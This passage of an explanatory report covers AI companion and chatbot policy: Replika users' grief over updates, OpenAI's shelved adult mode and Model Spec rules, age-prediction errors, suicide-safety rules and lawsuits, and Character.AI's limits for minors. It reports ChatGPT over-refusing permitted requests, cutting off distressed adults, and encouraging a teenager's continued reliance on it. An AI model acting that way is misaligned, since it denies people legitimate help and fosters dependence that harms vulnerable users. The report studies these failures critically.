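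The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Users rated the loss of identity and their mourning on the same page, so the experiment cannot firmly establish that one led to the other. They were also predicting how they would feel about a hypothetical update. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey, from the same research, of Replika users soon after the 2023 update. Those who perceived more change in their companion's identity reported more mourning and worse mental health, but the survey cannot show which came first.

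In another experiment, 302 users imagined that their companion had improved. Better language skills raised average mourning from 14 to 21. Learning that the companion could now talk to thousands of people at once, and was in love with more than 600 of them, raised it to 40. Users recognized both updates as technical improvements, so a decline in quality can't fully explain their mourning.

Ru (2026) proposes in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* that users judge whether a changed AI is still the same one mainly by the traits that matter in their relationship with it. Someone who uses a companion mainly for romance might accept a new voice but not a refusal to flirt, while someone who uses it to practice a language might accept the refusal but not the new voice. The theory is untested, but it would explain why a developer cannot predict users' distress from the size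 of a technical change.

### Abrupt removal or existing dependence?

Luka's decision to remove erotic roleplay suddenly may have caused the distress. Alternatively, Replika may have already made users dependent, and any change would have exposed that dependence. If dependence is the main cause, restoring the feature relieves the distress but leaves users just as vulnerable to the next update.

Two surveys suggest that some Replika users are very strongly attached to their companions. De Freitas and colleagues surveyed 101 users, who on average felt closer to their companion than to a close friend, but less close than to a family member. In a second survey, 120 users rated how much they would mourn losing Replika at an average of 64 out of 100, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favorite brand. Both surveys recruited from Replika's online communities, which probably attract its most devoted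 users.

However, attachment is not necessarily dependence. People grieve for pets without anyone concluding that the pets harmed them. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies that did not show either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction to robots and chatbots.

Other work suggests that AI companions could cause problems even without a disruptive update. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* (2026) describes a study in which users reported emotional support, but their online posts also showed more signs of distress. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) counts vulnerability to being discontinued as a harmful trait of the product. A company that encourages people to treat software as a partner is then partly responsible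 for what happens when it has to change that software.

Not every change causes such distress. "Ask Replika" produced no comparable reaction, and in the experiment, better language skills caused little mourning. But changes other than removing sexual content can cause it too. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users mourned the old model in much the same way, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*.

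Do and colleagues made the broadest comparison, analyzing 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before to 14 days after each of 19 disruptions. They used unrelated forums to account for wider changes in mood. The odds that a post contained anxious language rose by 10 percent, and the odds that it contained suicidal language rose by about 11.5 percent. For example, if 1 percent of posts had contained suicidal language before a disruption, about 1.11 percent would afterward. The estimate for suicidal language is uncertain, and its 95 percent interval includes no change.

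Distress rose more when a change removed something that supported the relationship, such as romantic roleplay or access to a particular model. Loneliness also rose more when companies offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or keep using the old version. These differences suggest a company's choices affect the harm, however attached users already were. But 19 events is a small sample for comparing several risk factors, and the researchers had mostly selected changes already known to have upset users.

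The evidence on advance warning is mixed. Do and colleagues found no clear link between poor communication and the immediate rise in distress, but depressive language grew faster afterward when communication had been poor. They also cite an experiment by Kim and others in which warning people before ending an AI interaction reduced their sense of loss, especially among the most attached.

*Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found associations between disruptions, earlier vulnerability and distress, but no proof of causation. The studies mostly relied on self-reports rather than clinical diagnoses. Some users tried to recreate their companions on other services, while others turned back toward human relationships.

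The most plausible explanation is that attachment made people vulnerable to distress when the companion abruptly rejected them. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to compare users who lost a feature suddenly with similarly attached users who lost the same feature gradually. Nobody appears to have done this with a real companion app.

Companies have little experience of making such changes gently. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found no platform that had deliberately designed a way for these relationships to end. Governments may make the problem more common. China's ban on AI services "that lead to emotional dependence" took effect in July 2026, and some users soon reported an "emotional void", according to Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026). Such a ban may protect people who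 have not yet formed an attachment, but it takes companions away from those who have. Luka's March 2023 compromise treated the two groups differently, but only after existing users had spent seven weeks without the companions they knew.

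## OpenAI and erotica: from the first Model Spec to the shelved adult mode

OpenAI promised erotica to adult ChatGPT users in October 2025 but shelved the plan, known as adult mode, in March 2026, before it launched. Luka, by contrast, took erotic roleplay away from customers who already had it. OpenAI had loosened its written rules on sexual content in February 2025 and does not appear to have tightened them for adults since. Whether it reversed itself therefore depends on whether one looks at the Model Spec, the usage policies that bind its customers, or what ChatGPT wrote.

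### The train story, refused and then approved

The first Model Spec, a draft dated May 8, 2024, had six rules. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) lists "Don't respond with NSFW content" among them, along with rules on obeying the law and protecting privacy. That month, Elizabeth Nolan Brown, a journalist at the magazine Reason, quoted the definition of NSFW content, which covered anything unsuitable for a conversation in a professional setting and could include erotica, extreme gore, slurs and unsolicited profanity. This definition is based more on manners than on harm, and it would exclude love scenes like those in many ordinary novels.

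The 2024 draft of the Model Spec included a request for a steamy story set on a train. The correct answer was "Sorry, I can't help with that", according to GZERO Media, and OpenAI marked as wrong a story that began with the couple's sexual tension. OpenAI used the same request again in 2025, and by October of that year it approved a non-explicit version of the story.

OpenAI presented the 2024 ban as provisional from the start. In a note beside the rule, the company said it was exploring whether it could responsibly offer NSFW content "in age-appropriate contexts" through ChatGPT and to outside developers. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (2024), a US campaign group, objected to the note in July, pointing out that OpenAI had publicly committed to principles for preventing child sexual abuse in generative AI. But users and developers asked for a "grown-up mode", and Sam Altman, OpenAI's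 chief executive, publicly agreed with the idea in December 2024, according to TechYes.

On February 12, 2025, OpenAI replaced the single NSFW rule with three categories:

- Prohibited content covered only sexual content involving minors. The model could not produce it or even rework a text that the user supplied.
- Restricted content covered dangerous information and sensitive personal data. The model could rework the user's own text, for example by translating it.
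- Sensitive content covered erotica and gore. The model could rework it, and could write it only in suitable contexts.

Erotica thus stopped being forbidden outright but did not become freely available. Wilkins, in *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut*, quotes the Spec's sentence that "only sexual content involving minors is considered prohibited". A reader unaware that "prohibited" was the name of one category could easily conclude that everything else was allowed. Fortune (2025) more precisely described the change as allowing written erotica in appropriate contexts and moving away from what OpenAI called "AI paternalism".

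The exception for creative contexts also caused confusion. Every short story is creative, so a user could reasonably think the exception covered any erotic story. But in the train example, OpenAI wanted the explicit part left out of a story that someone had simply asked for, which suggests a narrower exception. The Spec did not explain what else a writer would have to say about a project to get an explicit scene.

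OpenAI also announced in February that it would stop writing a blog post for every update to the Spec and directed readers to the published versions instead. The later changes it did announce mostly concerned teenagers. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) added principles in December for users aged 13 to 17, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August update that clarified how the model should handle relationships with teenagers.

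Mowshowitz found the October 29, 2026 version of the Model Spec "philosophically and practically similar" to its predecessor. This suggests that the new version neither lifted the limits on erotica nor restored the 2024 ban, but the evidence is indirect because he was judging the Spec as a whole.

### What customers may do and what the model should write

The usage policies are looser than the Spec on this subject. The version that took effect on November 20, 2026 bans sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content, the sexualization of anyone under 18 and the exposure of minors to graphic sexual content, but not erotica about consenting adults. OpenAI had used the same words about sexual violence and non-consensual content in October 2025, two weeks after Altman announced the plan for erotica. None of the changelog entries for 2025 and 2026 mentions sexual content for adults, so the company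 seems to have announced and shelved adult mode without changing its usage policies on the subject.

Comparing the November 2026 policies with the 2025 Spec shows where an adult would run into a refusal:

| What an adult asks for | Usage policies | Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| A factual answer about sex | No ban | Answer |
| A translation of the user's own explicit text | No ban | Translate |
| A love story without explicit detail | No ban | Write it |
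| An explicit story about consenting adults | No ban | Leave out the explicit detail, unless the context justifies it |
| A sexual story about a minor | Banned | Refuse |

The policies also ban "circumventing our safeguards", so an adult who tricks ChatGPT into writing an explicit story about consenting adults breaks the rules, even though the policies don't forbid the story itself.

The Spec is stricter partly because it takes OpenAI's reputation into account. The 2024 draft listed "Reflect well on OpenAI" as an objective. In the 2025 version, OpenAI says it wants to maintain its "license to operate" by protecting itself from legal and reputational harm. Mastercard's rule about damage to its goodwill rests on a similar concern. Concern for reputation can justify refusing lawful fiction that harms nobody, and it can weaken or strengthen with public opinion even when the fiction stays the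 same.

### Erotica for minors, refusals for adults

In April 2025, two months after OpenAI loosened the Spec, TechCrunch reported that ChatGPT would write explicit sexual stories for accounts with registered ages of 13 to 17. OpenAI said a bug had allowed replies outside its guidelines and that it was deploying a fix. The Spec limited erotica even for adults, so the stories would have broken the written rule whatever the user's age.

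The timing suggests that OpenAI may have gone too far in training its models to refuse less, but does not prove it. The fault does show that knowing a user's age is not enough. OpenAI had a birth date for each test account that identified the user as a minor, and the model wrote the stories anyway. Even perfect age prediction would not have prevented this.

Adults complained of the opposite problem. In a thread on OpenAI's community forum titled "The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No", a user reported that ChatGPT had said it would never allow explicit content again, despite Altman's announcement. A chatbot's statement about its developer's plans is poor evidence, since the model may have no information about them. But the title describes the mismatch fairly well if "policy" means the usage policies.

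ChatGPT was following the Spec if it declined to write an explicit scene for its own sake, but it was over-refusing if it declined to discuss intercourse factually or to translate an explicit passage from the user's own novel, since the Spec allowed both. Complaints that mix the two kinds of refusal can't show how often the model over-refused.

OpenAI's own tests don't show how many of the millions of requests about sex are wrongly refused, either. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) released a set of tests for how well models follow the Spec. According to OpenAI, the tests try to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. They are good for spotting a section that models follow poorly, but they have too few examples to estimate the number of wrong refusals.

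### From announcement to shelving

On October 14, 2025, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about users' mental health, and admitted that the restrictions made it less useful and enjoyable for people without such problems. He said the company now had better safety tools and could relax most of the restrictions. It would allow "erotica for verified adults" in December, once it had introduced age-gating more fully, on the principle that it should treat adult users like adults. After a day of criticism, he added that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to age limits for R-rated films.

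OpenAI told Fortune that the announcement built on the latest release of the Model Spec. The version published on October 27, thirteen days after Altman's post, still prohibited erotica outside suitable contexts. This was consistent with the announcement because OpenAI could have lifted the rule for verified adults with a system message. But someone comparing versions of the Spec would have found no sign of the most publicized change to ChatGPT's sexual content rules that year.

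OpenAI did not release the feature in December. Built In's *ChatGPT Is Relaxing Its Rules Around Sexual Content* reports that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, gave a new date of early 2026. OpenAI wanted to improve its age prediction first.

On January 20, 2026, OpenAI began introducing age prediction to ChatGPT worldwide, except in the European Union, where it was to follow some weeks later. The system estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as the user's stated age, how long the account has existed and the times of day the user is active. If the user is probably a minor, or the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies its protections for teenagers. An adult placed under these protections can have them removed by sending a selfie to Persona, an outside verification company.

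That same month, members of OpenAI's council of outside experts on well-being objected strongly to adult mode, according to a Wall Street Journal report in March. They feared that erotic conversations would make users emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would get access to it. One of them warned that OpenAI risked creating an erotic companion that also encouraged a vulnerable user toward suicide. OpenAI had announced the council on the day of Altman's post.

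In early March, OpenAI delayed the feature again. It said it still believed in treating adults like adults, but that getting the experience right would take more time and other work mattered to more users. Later that month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved adult mode indefinitely after staff and investors raised concerns. The company wanted to study the long-term effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding what to do.

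OpenAI does not appear to have revived the plan by early December 2026. Its October 2026 changes to its usage policies clarified protections for children and teenagers, among other subjects, but did not mention an adult setting. The promise had lasted a little over five months, compared with nine months for the May 2024 ban on NSFW content, which OpenAI had called provisional.

### How many people a 12 percent error affects

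The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's age-prediction system had at one point classed about 12 percent of minors as adults. No figure seems to be public for how many adults it classed as minors, and OpenAI may have improved the system since.

Suppose one billion people use ChatGPT and 100 million of them are under 18. If the system misses 12 percent of the minors, it treats 12 million of them as adults and correctly identifies 88 million. The number of adults it restricts by mistake depends on the unpublished rate:

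| Adults wrongly classed as minors | Number of adults | Share of accounts classed as minors that belong to adults |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 million | 9% |
| 5% | 45 million | 34% |
| 10% | 90 million | 51% |

Adults outnumber minors nine to one in this example, so even with a modest error rate among adults, misclassified adults make up much of the teenage group. OpenAI applies teenage protections whenever the system is unsure, which catches more minors but also restricts more adults.

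The choice of denominator matters here as much as it did for Pornhub. In every row of the table, the 12 million minors wrongly classed as adults make up only about 1.4 percent of all accounts classed as adult. It would be true both that more than 98 percent of the people with access would be adults, as a defender of adult mode could say, and that about one minor in eight would get through, as an opponent could say.

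Far fewer than 12 million minors would probably use the feature. If one in ten of the 12 million missed tried to turn it on, that would be 1.2 million. If OpenAI then asked for proof of age and stopped 95 percent of them, 60,000 would remain. But the teenagers most interested in erotica are the most likely to give a false birth date or borrow an adult's account, so the error rate for this group is probably higher than the average for all minors.

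Altman had promised erotica to "verified" adults, which suggests proof of age rather than an estimate. Verification would let in fewer minors, but some adults have no suitable document, and others would refuse to link their face or identity to an account used for sexual stories. A company therefore has to decide how much of adults' privacy to give up to keep more minors out.

### What the two sides disagreed about

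Altman appealed to autonomy, arguing that adults can buy an erotic novel without a company deciding whether it is good for them, and that ChatGPT should be no stricter. His comparison with R-rated films supports an age limit, but it fits chatbots badly in one respect. Unlike a film, which is the same for every viewer, a chatbot responds to one person, can remember what they like and can keep the conversation going for months.

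That was the advisers' main objection, and better age checks would not answer it, because adults can become dependent too. The distress of Replika's users partly supports this concern, but it does not show that erotica created their attachment. Asking ChatGPT for one explicit scene in a novel is also very different from talking to the same AI romantic partner every night. OpenAI could have allowed adults to do the first while limiting the second, but its staff would have had to define when a story becomes a relationship.

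The April 2025 fault supported child-safety groups' argument by showing that ChatGPT could give erotica to minors even when the Spec restricted it for everyone and the accounts listed the correct ages. Adult mode would have required OpenAI to train a model to write explicit scenes well, then rely on its controls to keep minors from using that ability. These groups considered it safer to keep the model from writing erotica for anyone, because that did not depend on sorting users correctly by age.

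The Financial Times described the investors' concern as commercial. Erotica might bring in some subscribers, but a scandal involving a child could damage a business that also sells to schools, companies and governments. An investor could agree with Altman about adult freedom and still conclude that OpenAI had little to gain from offering erotica.

Adult users had the least influence over the decision. Wilkins writes that some had spent months begging OpenAI to relax its restrictions. Ji, a researcher whom Fortune interviewed, thought the very public announcement was meant to show them that the company had heard. The February 2025 Spec, the usage policies and Altman's statements all suggested looser restrictions, but ChatGPT still left out the explicit parts. Shelving the feature gave these users reason to doubt OpenAI's next announcement, even though they lost nothing they had been using.

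### Pressure from inside the company

The recorded objections to adult mode came from OpenAI's own advisers, staff and investors while the product was still unreleased. No app store or card network is known to have threatened the company over it. Tumblr, Pornhub and Replika, by contrast, had faced pressure from outside.

Outside pressure may still have shaped thinking inside OpenAI. Families had sued the company over the suicides of ChatGPT users, and regulators were pursuing xAI that same winter over sexual images made with Grok. People at OpenAI could see for themselves how a similar scandal would damage the company. If so, the social media platforms' experience served as a warning, and OpenAI's decision would look voluntary to anyone who looked only for explicit outside demands.

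OpenAI may also have shelved adult mode because it took too much attention. In March 2026 the company was cutting back on projects outside its main business, and that month it also announced the closure of Sora, its video app. The two explanations are compatible, since a company short of time has most reason to drop a feature that its advisers and investors already dislike. But they have different implications for whether OpenAI revives adult mode, because a staff shortage can pass within a year, while the objections about dependence and minors would return with any new launch date.

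OpenAI also faced no user revolt like those that preceded the reversals at OnlyFans and Replika, because nobody had come to rely on ChatGPT's adult mode for income or a relationship. In early 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, which gave it some of the same commercial reasons to avoid erotica that have helped keep YouTube's ban on pornography in place.

OpenAI could revive adult mode without changing the Spec or its usage policies. It would need a model trained to write explicit scenes and an age check it was willing to defend.

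## ChatGPT and Character.AI: rules on suicide and self-harm

In October 2025, Sam Altman promised to relax OpenAI's caution about mental health, much of which was only weeks old. OpenAI had introduced the newer measures after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued the company over his suicide. Character.AI, a service where people talk to AI characters, faced similar lawsuits and imposed a broader limit in November 2025, when it stopped letting minors hold open-ended conversations with its characters.

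### The Raine lawsuit and the rules before it

Adam Raine died in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT about self-harm. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman on August 26. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims for wrongful death, negligence and strict products liability, which can make a company liable for a defective product even if it was careful. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), the family alleged that OpenAI had rushed out GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to compete with Google. They wanted OpenAI to verify users' ages, give parents control over minors' accounts and automatically end conversations about methods of suicide or self-harm.

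In October, the family amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its rules twice before Adam's death. *News Alert* (2025), a summary from the family's side, and quotations in TIME give this sequence:

| Date of the rules | What they told the model to do when a user discussed self-harm |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse, with a reply such as "I can't answer that" |
| May 2024 | Do not change or quit the conversation, and do not encourage self-harm |
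| February 2025 | Take care in risky situations, and try to prevent imminent harm |

The first change clearly reversed the rule on whether ChatGPT should talk about suicide and self-harm, though OpenAI still banned encouragement. The family's account of the second change is less convincing. They say OpenAI downgraded the ban on encouragement to "take care", but Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Do not encourage self-harm" among the February 2025 rules.

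The family's argument about the word "imminent" is stronger. Adam talked about suicide for months, and a model that checks for immediate danger could miss a risk that builds that slowly. OpenAI worked on the same weakness in October 2025, when it revised the Model Spec to make the model give more weight to indirect signs of risk.

ChatGPT may have moved beyond bare refusals about a year before OpenAI's published rules did. OpenAI says in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions, respond with empathy and steer people toward help.

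According to the *News Alert*, Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to 300 a day in April, and the share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6 to 17 percent. His family blames the February rule change. The timing is consistent with that, but one person's record isn't enough to distinguish the effect of a new rule from the effect of a worsening illness, which could also have led him to use ChatGPT more.

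OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company argued ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. OpenAI said his full chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused his death.

The referrals show that ChatGPT often detected the danger, but not that its other replies were safe. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that went against its safeguards.

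### Tighter rules in autumn 2025

OpenAI said that recent cases of people using ChatGPT during crises had led it to share its plans sooner than intended. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that in early September the company announced it was beginning to send conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which it said applied safety guidelines more consistently. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) explains that by October the company was sending many of these conversations instead to the faster GPT-5 Instant, which it had just retrained to respond better to distress.

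OpenAI also introduced parental controls in September and announced stricter rules for teenagers. The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out New Safety Controls for Teen ChatGPT Users* summarizes the rules as a ban on flirting and on discussing suicide or self-harm, with alerts to parents or the authorities if danger was imminent. Besides the lawsuit, OpenAI was under pressure from a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into AI companions, opened days earlier, and a Senate hearing on chatbots scheduled for the day of the announcement.

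On October 14, Altman promised to relax most restrictions. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI published the more cautious Spec. OpenAI could do both by relaxing its rules for most adults while becoming more careful with people in distress, but it would have to tell the two groups apart.

In December, OpenAI added under-18 principles to the Spec. They committed the company to putting teenagers' safety ahead of other goals, encouraging offline support, treating teenagers neither as children nor as adults, and being open about what to expect. OpenAI said the model should take extra care when discussing self-harm, disordered eating and requests to keep unsafe behavior secret, which is looser than the ban on discussion that The AI Track had described in September. OpenAI also said the model should urge the teenager to contact emergency services if danger was imminent.

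### How many users show signs of suicidal planning

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.15 percent of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society calculated that this was about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. An estimated 0.07 percent, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and the two groups overlap.

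These figures measure how many people express such thoughts to ChatGPT, not how many have them because of it. They are also uncertain because OpenAI's classifiers are imperfect and the conversations are rare. If a classifier wrongly flagged only 0.15 percent of other users, it would produce about 1.2 million false alarms a week, as many as the real cases. OpenAI acknowledged that it had to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the dangerous conversations.

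### Higher scores on deliberately hard tests

OpenAI published test scores for ChatGPT's default model before and after the October 3 update. Another language model graded the replies, and each score is the share that did not break OpenAI's rules:

| Test | August 15 model | October 3 model | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health (delusions, psychosis, mania) | 0.273 | 0.926 | 90% |
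| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.507 | 0.976 | 95% |
| Self-harm: intent | 0.874 | 0.933 | 47% |
| Self-harm: instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 | 44% |

The updated model's largest gains were in areas other than self-harm, the subject of the Raine suit, and it still failed 11 percent of the tests on self-harm instructions.

OpenAI built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly and warned that the error rates did not represent average traffic, so the model did not necessarily give dangerous instructions in 11 percent of ordinary conversations about self-harm. Testing on an existing model's failures can also exaggerate a new model's improvement. For example, if two equally good models each fail a random tenth of all prompts, the first would score 0 and the second about 90 percent on a test made only from the first model's failures.

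Other evidence suggests that the improvement was real but smaller than the most dramatic scores imply. OpenAI estimated that unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm fell by 65 percent in actual use. Clinicians who compared 630 replies to difficult prompts on these subjects found 52 percent fewer undesirable answers from the newer model than from GPT-4o. However, across the subjects OpenAI studied, two experts agreed on whether an answer was good only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

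The scores in the table also measure only whether a model avoids writing forbidden content. A model that refused every message would presumably score close to 1.0, even though it would turn away everyone who needed to talk.

### ChatGPT for Teens

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and study tools that it turns on for users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom it estimates to be under 18. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI promised parents with linked accounts alerts about eating disorders, in addition to the existing safety alerts. It also said that ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

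Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested four leading chatbots in November 2025. *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) found that they had improved on explicit suicide and self-harm content but still could not safely handle the full range of mental health conditions. In October 2026, the group published a test of the teen version and rated it an "unacceptable risk".

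For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers ran the same prompts on teenage accounts before and after the launch. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. The replies changed as follows:

| Replies to the 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
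| Referred to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave a hotline, professional or general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language | 88% | 78% |

The fall from 77 to 74 percent is about six prompts, which could easily be chance. Hotline referrals fell more, most steeply for depression, from 63 to 3 percent. On suicide and self-harm, the share of responses that named a hotline fell from 88 to 77 percent, while the share that gave any resource stayed at 88. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new teen settings may not be the cause.

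The reviewers judged much of what ChatGPT told teenagers to be clinically sound, and ChatGPT did not directly facilitate suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Its main failures were in connecting teenagers with help.

The parental alerts did worse. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent and explicitly disclosed a crisis in conversations that lasted up to an hour, but no parent received an alert. OpenAI, which reviewed a draft, replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and it added this to a help page. Common Sense Media stood by its interpretation and said some of its accounts had been linked for longer than that, but did not say how many.

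OpenAI's explanation could therefore account for some of the missing alerts, but not all of them. It also reveals a problem, because a parent who links an account out of worry one evening may not know that alerts will not work yet. Alerts did arrive on accounts that testers used for weeks. Before the launch, one came three hours after the first serious disclosure and another came three days after. The two after the launch each came within an hour of testing on the subject.

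The new limits on emotional dependence had little visible effect. When a teenager said their friends were worried about their use of ChatGPT, it replied "You don't have to stop talking to me" both before and after the launch. In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said that the new version was not acting very differently from the old one and that parents would not realize this. Accounts registered to 19-year-olds never switched to the teen version, even when testers said they were 13.

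### Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI lets users talk at length with invented characters, some of them romantic. In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had become attached to one of its characters. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group that represents families in such cases, says it co-filed the first lawsuits against the company. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) concluded in April 2025 that no one under 18 should use Character.AI or similar companion apps.

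On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for minors by November 25, starting with a limit of two hours a day. Teenagers could still use other features, such as making stories and videos. In January 2026, the company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families.

Character.AI's rule bars minors from open-ended chat on any topic. Its software therefore has to judge only who is a minor. It does not have to recognize a crisis, which OpenAI's systems sometimes fail to do. But the rule also stops harmless conversations. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users of all ages show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. If the rate were the same among Character.AI's young users, the rule would take open-ended chat away from more than 600 others for each user who showed such signs. The true rate among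 teenagers on a companion app could be much higher, and the rule was also meant to protect those who were becoming dependent.

Replika's users lost erotic roleplay overnight, whereas Character.AI gave teenagers almost four weeks' notice. Nobody appears to have published data on whether the notice reduced the teenagers' distress, or how many of them moved to ChatGPT or another companion app.

### Refusing, referring, staying or alerting

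A chatbot can respond to someone in crisis by refusing to continue, giving a hotline number, staying in the conversation, alerting another person, or some combination of these. ChatGPT usually refuses to give dangerous details, suggests outside help and keeps talking. OpenAI mainly has to weigh what the user gains from talking against the risk that the model might eventually write something harmful, whereas Instagram had to balance the needs of the person posting against those of other readers.

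Refusing the whole conversation is the surest way to prevent a dangerous answer, but it leaves the person without help. In autumn 2025, some adults complained online that when they wanted to talk through their distress, ChatGPT ended the conversation or switched them to a more cautious model. No reliable count of these complaints seems to exist. Altman admitted that the restrictions made ChatGPT less useful, but he was talking about people without mental health problems. Refusing only the dangerous part avoids much of this problem, and the teen test suggests that ChatGPT now usually does so.

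A hotline number is easy to add and can connect someone with a trained person. ChatGPT directs people in the United States to the 988 crisis line and people in Britain to Samaritans. But OpenAI counted more than 100 referrals in Adam Raine's case, and he still died. There is no public data on how many users contact a hotline after ChatGPT suggests one. In the teen test, ChatGPT also offered a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which needed one. Common Sense Media warned that teenagers might stop reading these referrals.

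A chatbot that stays in the conversation can find out how much danger the person is in. Before the teen version launched, nearly all of ChatGPT's replies to the crisis prompts contained a question, often a check on the user's immediate safety. Afterward, only 13 percent contained one. Many replies still invited the teenager to keep chatting, so ChatGPT was prolonging the conversation while doing less to assess the danger.

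Long conversations also give the model more chances to fail. OpenAI reported that its October 2025 model stayed over 95 percent reliable in difficult long conversations. Even at a low failure rate, though, failures accumulate with repeated use, as with AI Dungeon's filter.

In May 2026, OpenAI described "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into another for a limited time. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that its latest safety updates improved safe responses by 50 percent in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. It does not give the starting rate, so the share of safe responses could have risen from 40 to 60 percent or from 60 to 90. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries. This is some evidence that the summaries did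 not make ChatGPT overcautious in everyday use, but it does not show how they affected people who were sad and in no danger.

Alerting someone can bring help that a chatbot cannot provide, but a mistaken alert has worse consequences than showing a hotline number unnecessarily. For example, a teenager may be hiding their distress from an abusive parent, as one of Common Sense Media's test characters was. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy, but its teen rules the next month allowed for contacting the authorities.

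OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature lets an adult user name one other adult, who must agree to the role. OpenAI says that if software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify this person, and trained staff then review the case. Heise's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises* reports that the alert contains no chat content and that OpenAI aims to finish its review in under an hour. Human review should prevent many false alarms. But the user has to name someone in advance, so the feature will probably miss the most isolated people, who may have nobody to choose.

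### Lawsuits that could last years

The cases against OpenAI now involve adults as well as teenagers. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes a November 2025 suit by the parents of Zane Shamblin, who was 23. In June 2026, a Canadian mother sued over her daughter's death, according to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026). Stronger protections for minors do not address these claims about adults.

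California has brought many of the cases together in San Francisco, although the Raines opposed this. Swift (2026) reports that about two dozen suits had been filed by July, that lawyers expected 50 or more, and that the litigation could last years (*OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Tech Justice Law filed three more in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. A federal judge has let a case about a murder-suicide continue alongside a similar one in state court (Courthouse News, *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*).

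No court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT caused any of these deaths. But the lawsuits already give developers a reason to prefer refusals, because a family can show a jury a harmful reply much more easily than support that a chatbot did not give.

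## Grok: permissive sexual content and the restrictions of 2026

xAI also faces lawsuits over its chatbot, Grok, but much of the evidence against it appeared in public. Around the turn of 2026, users had Grok turn photographs of real people, mostly women, into sexualized images, which it posted on the social network X. xAI owned X as well as Grok. OpenAI shelved its erotica plan before launch, whereas xAI released permissive features first and restricted them only after they had caused harm.

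### From written permission to a "spicy" setting

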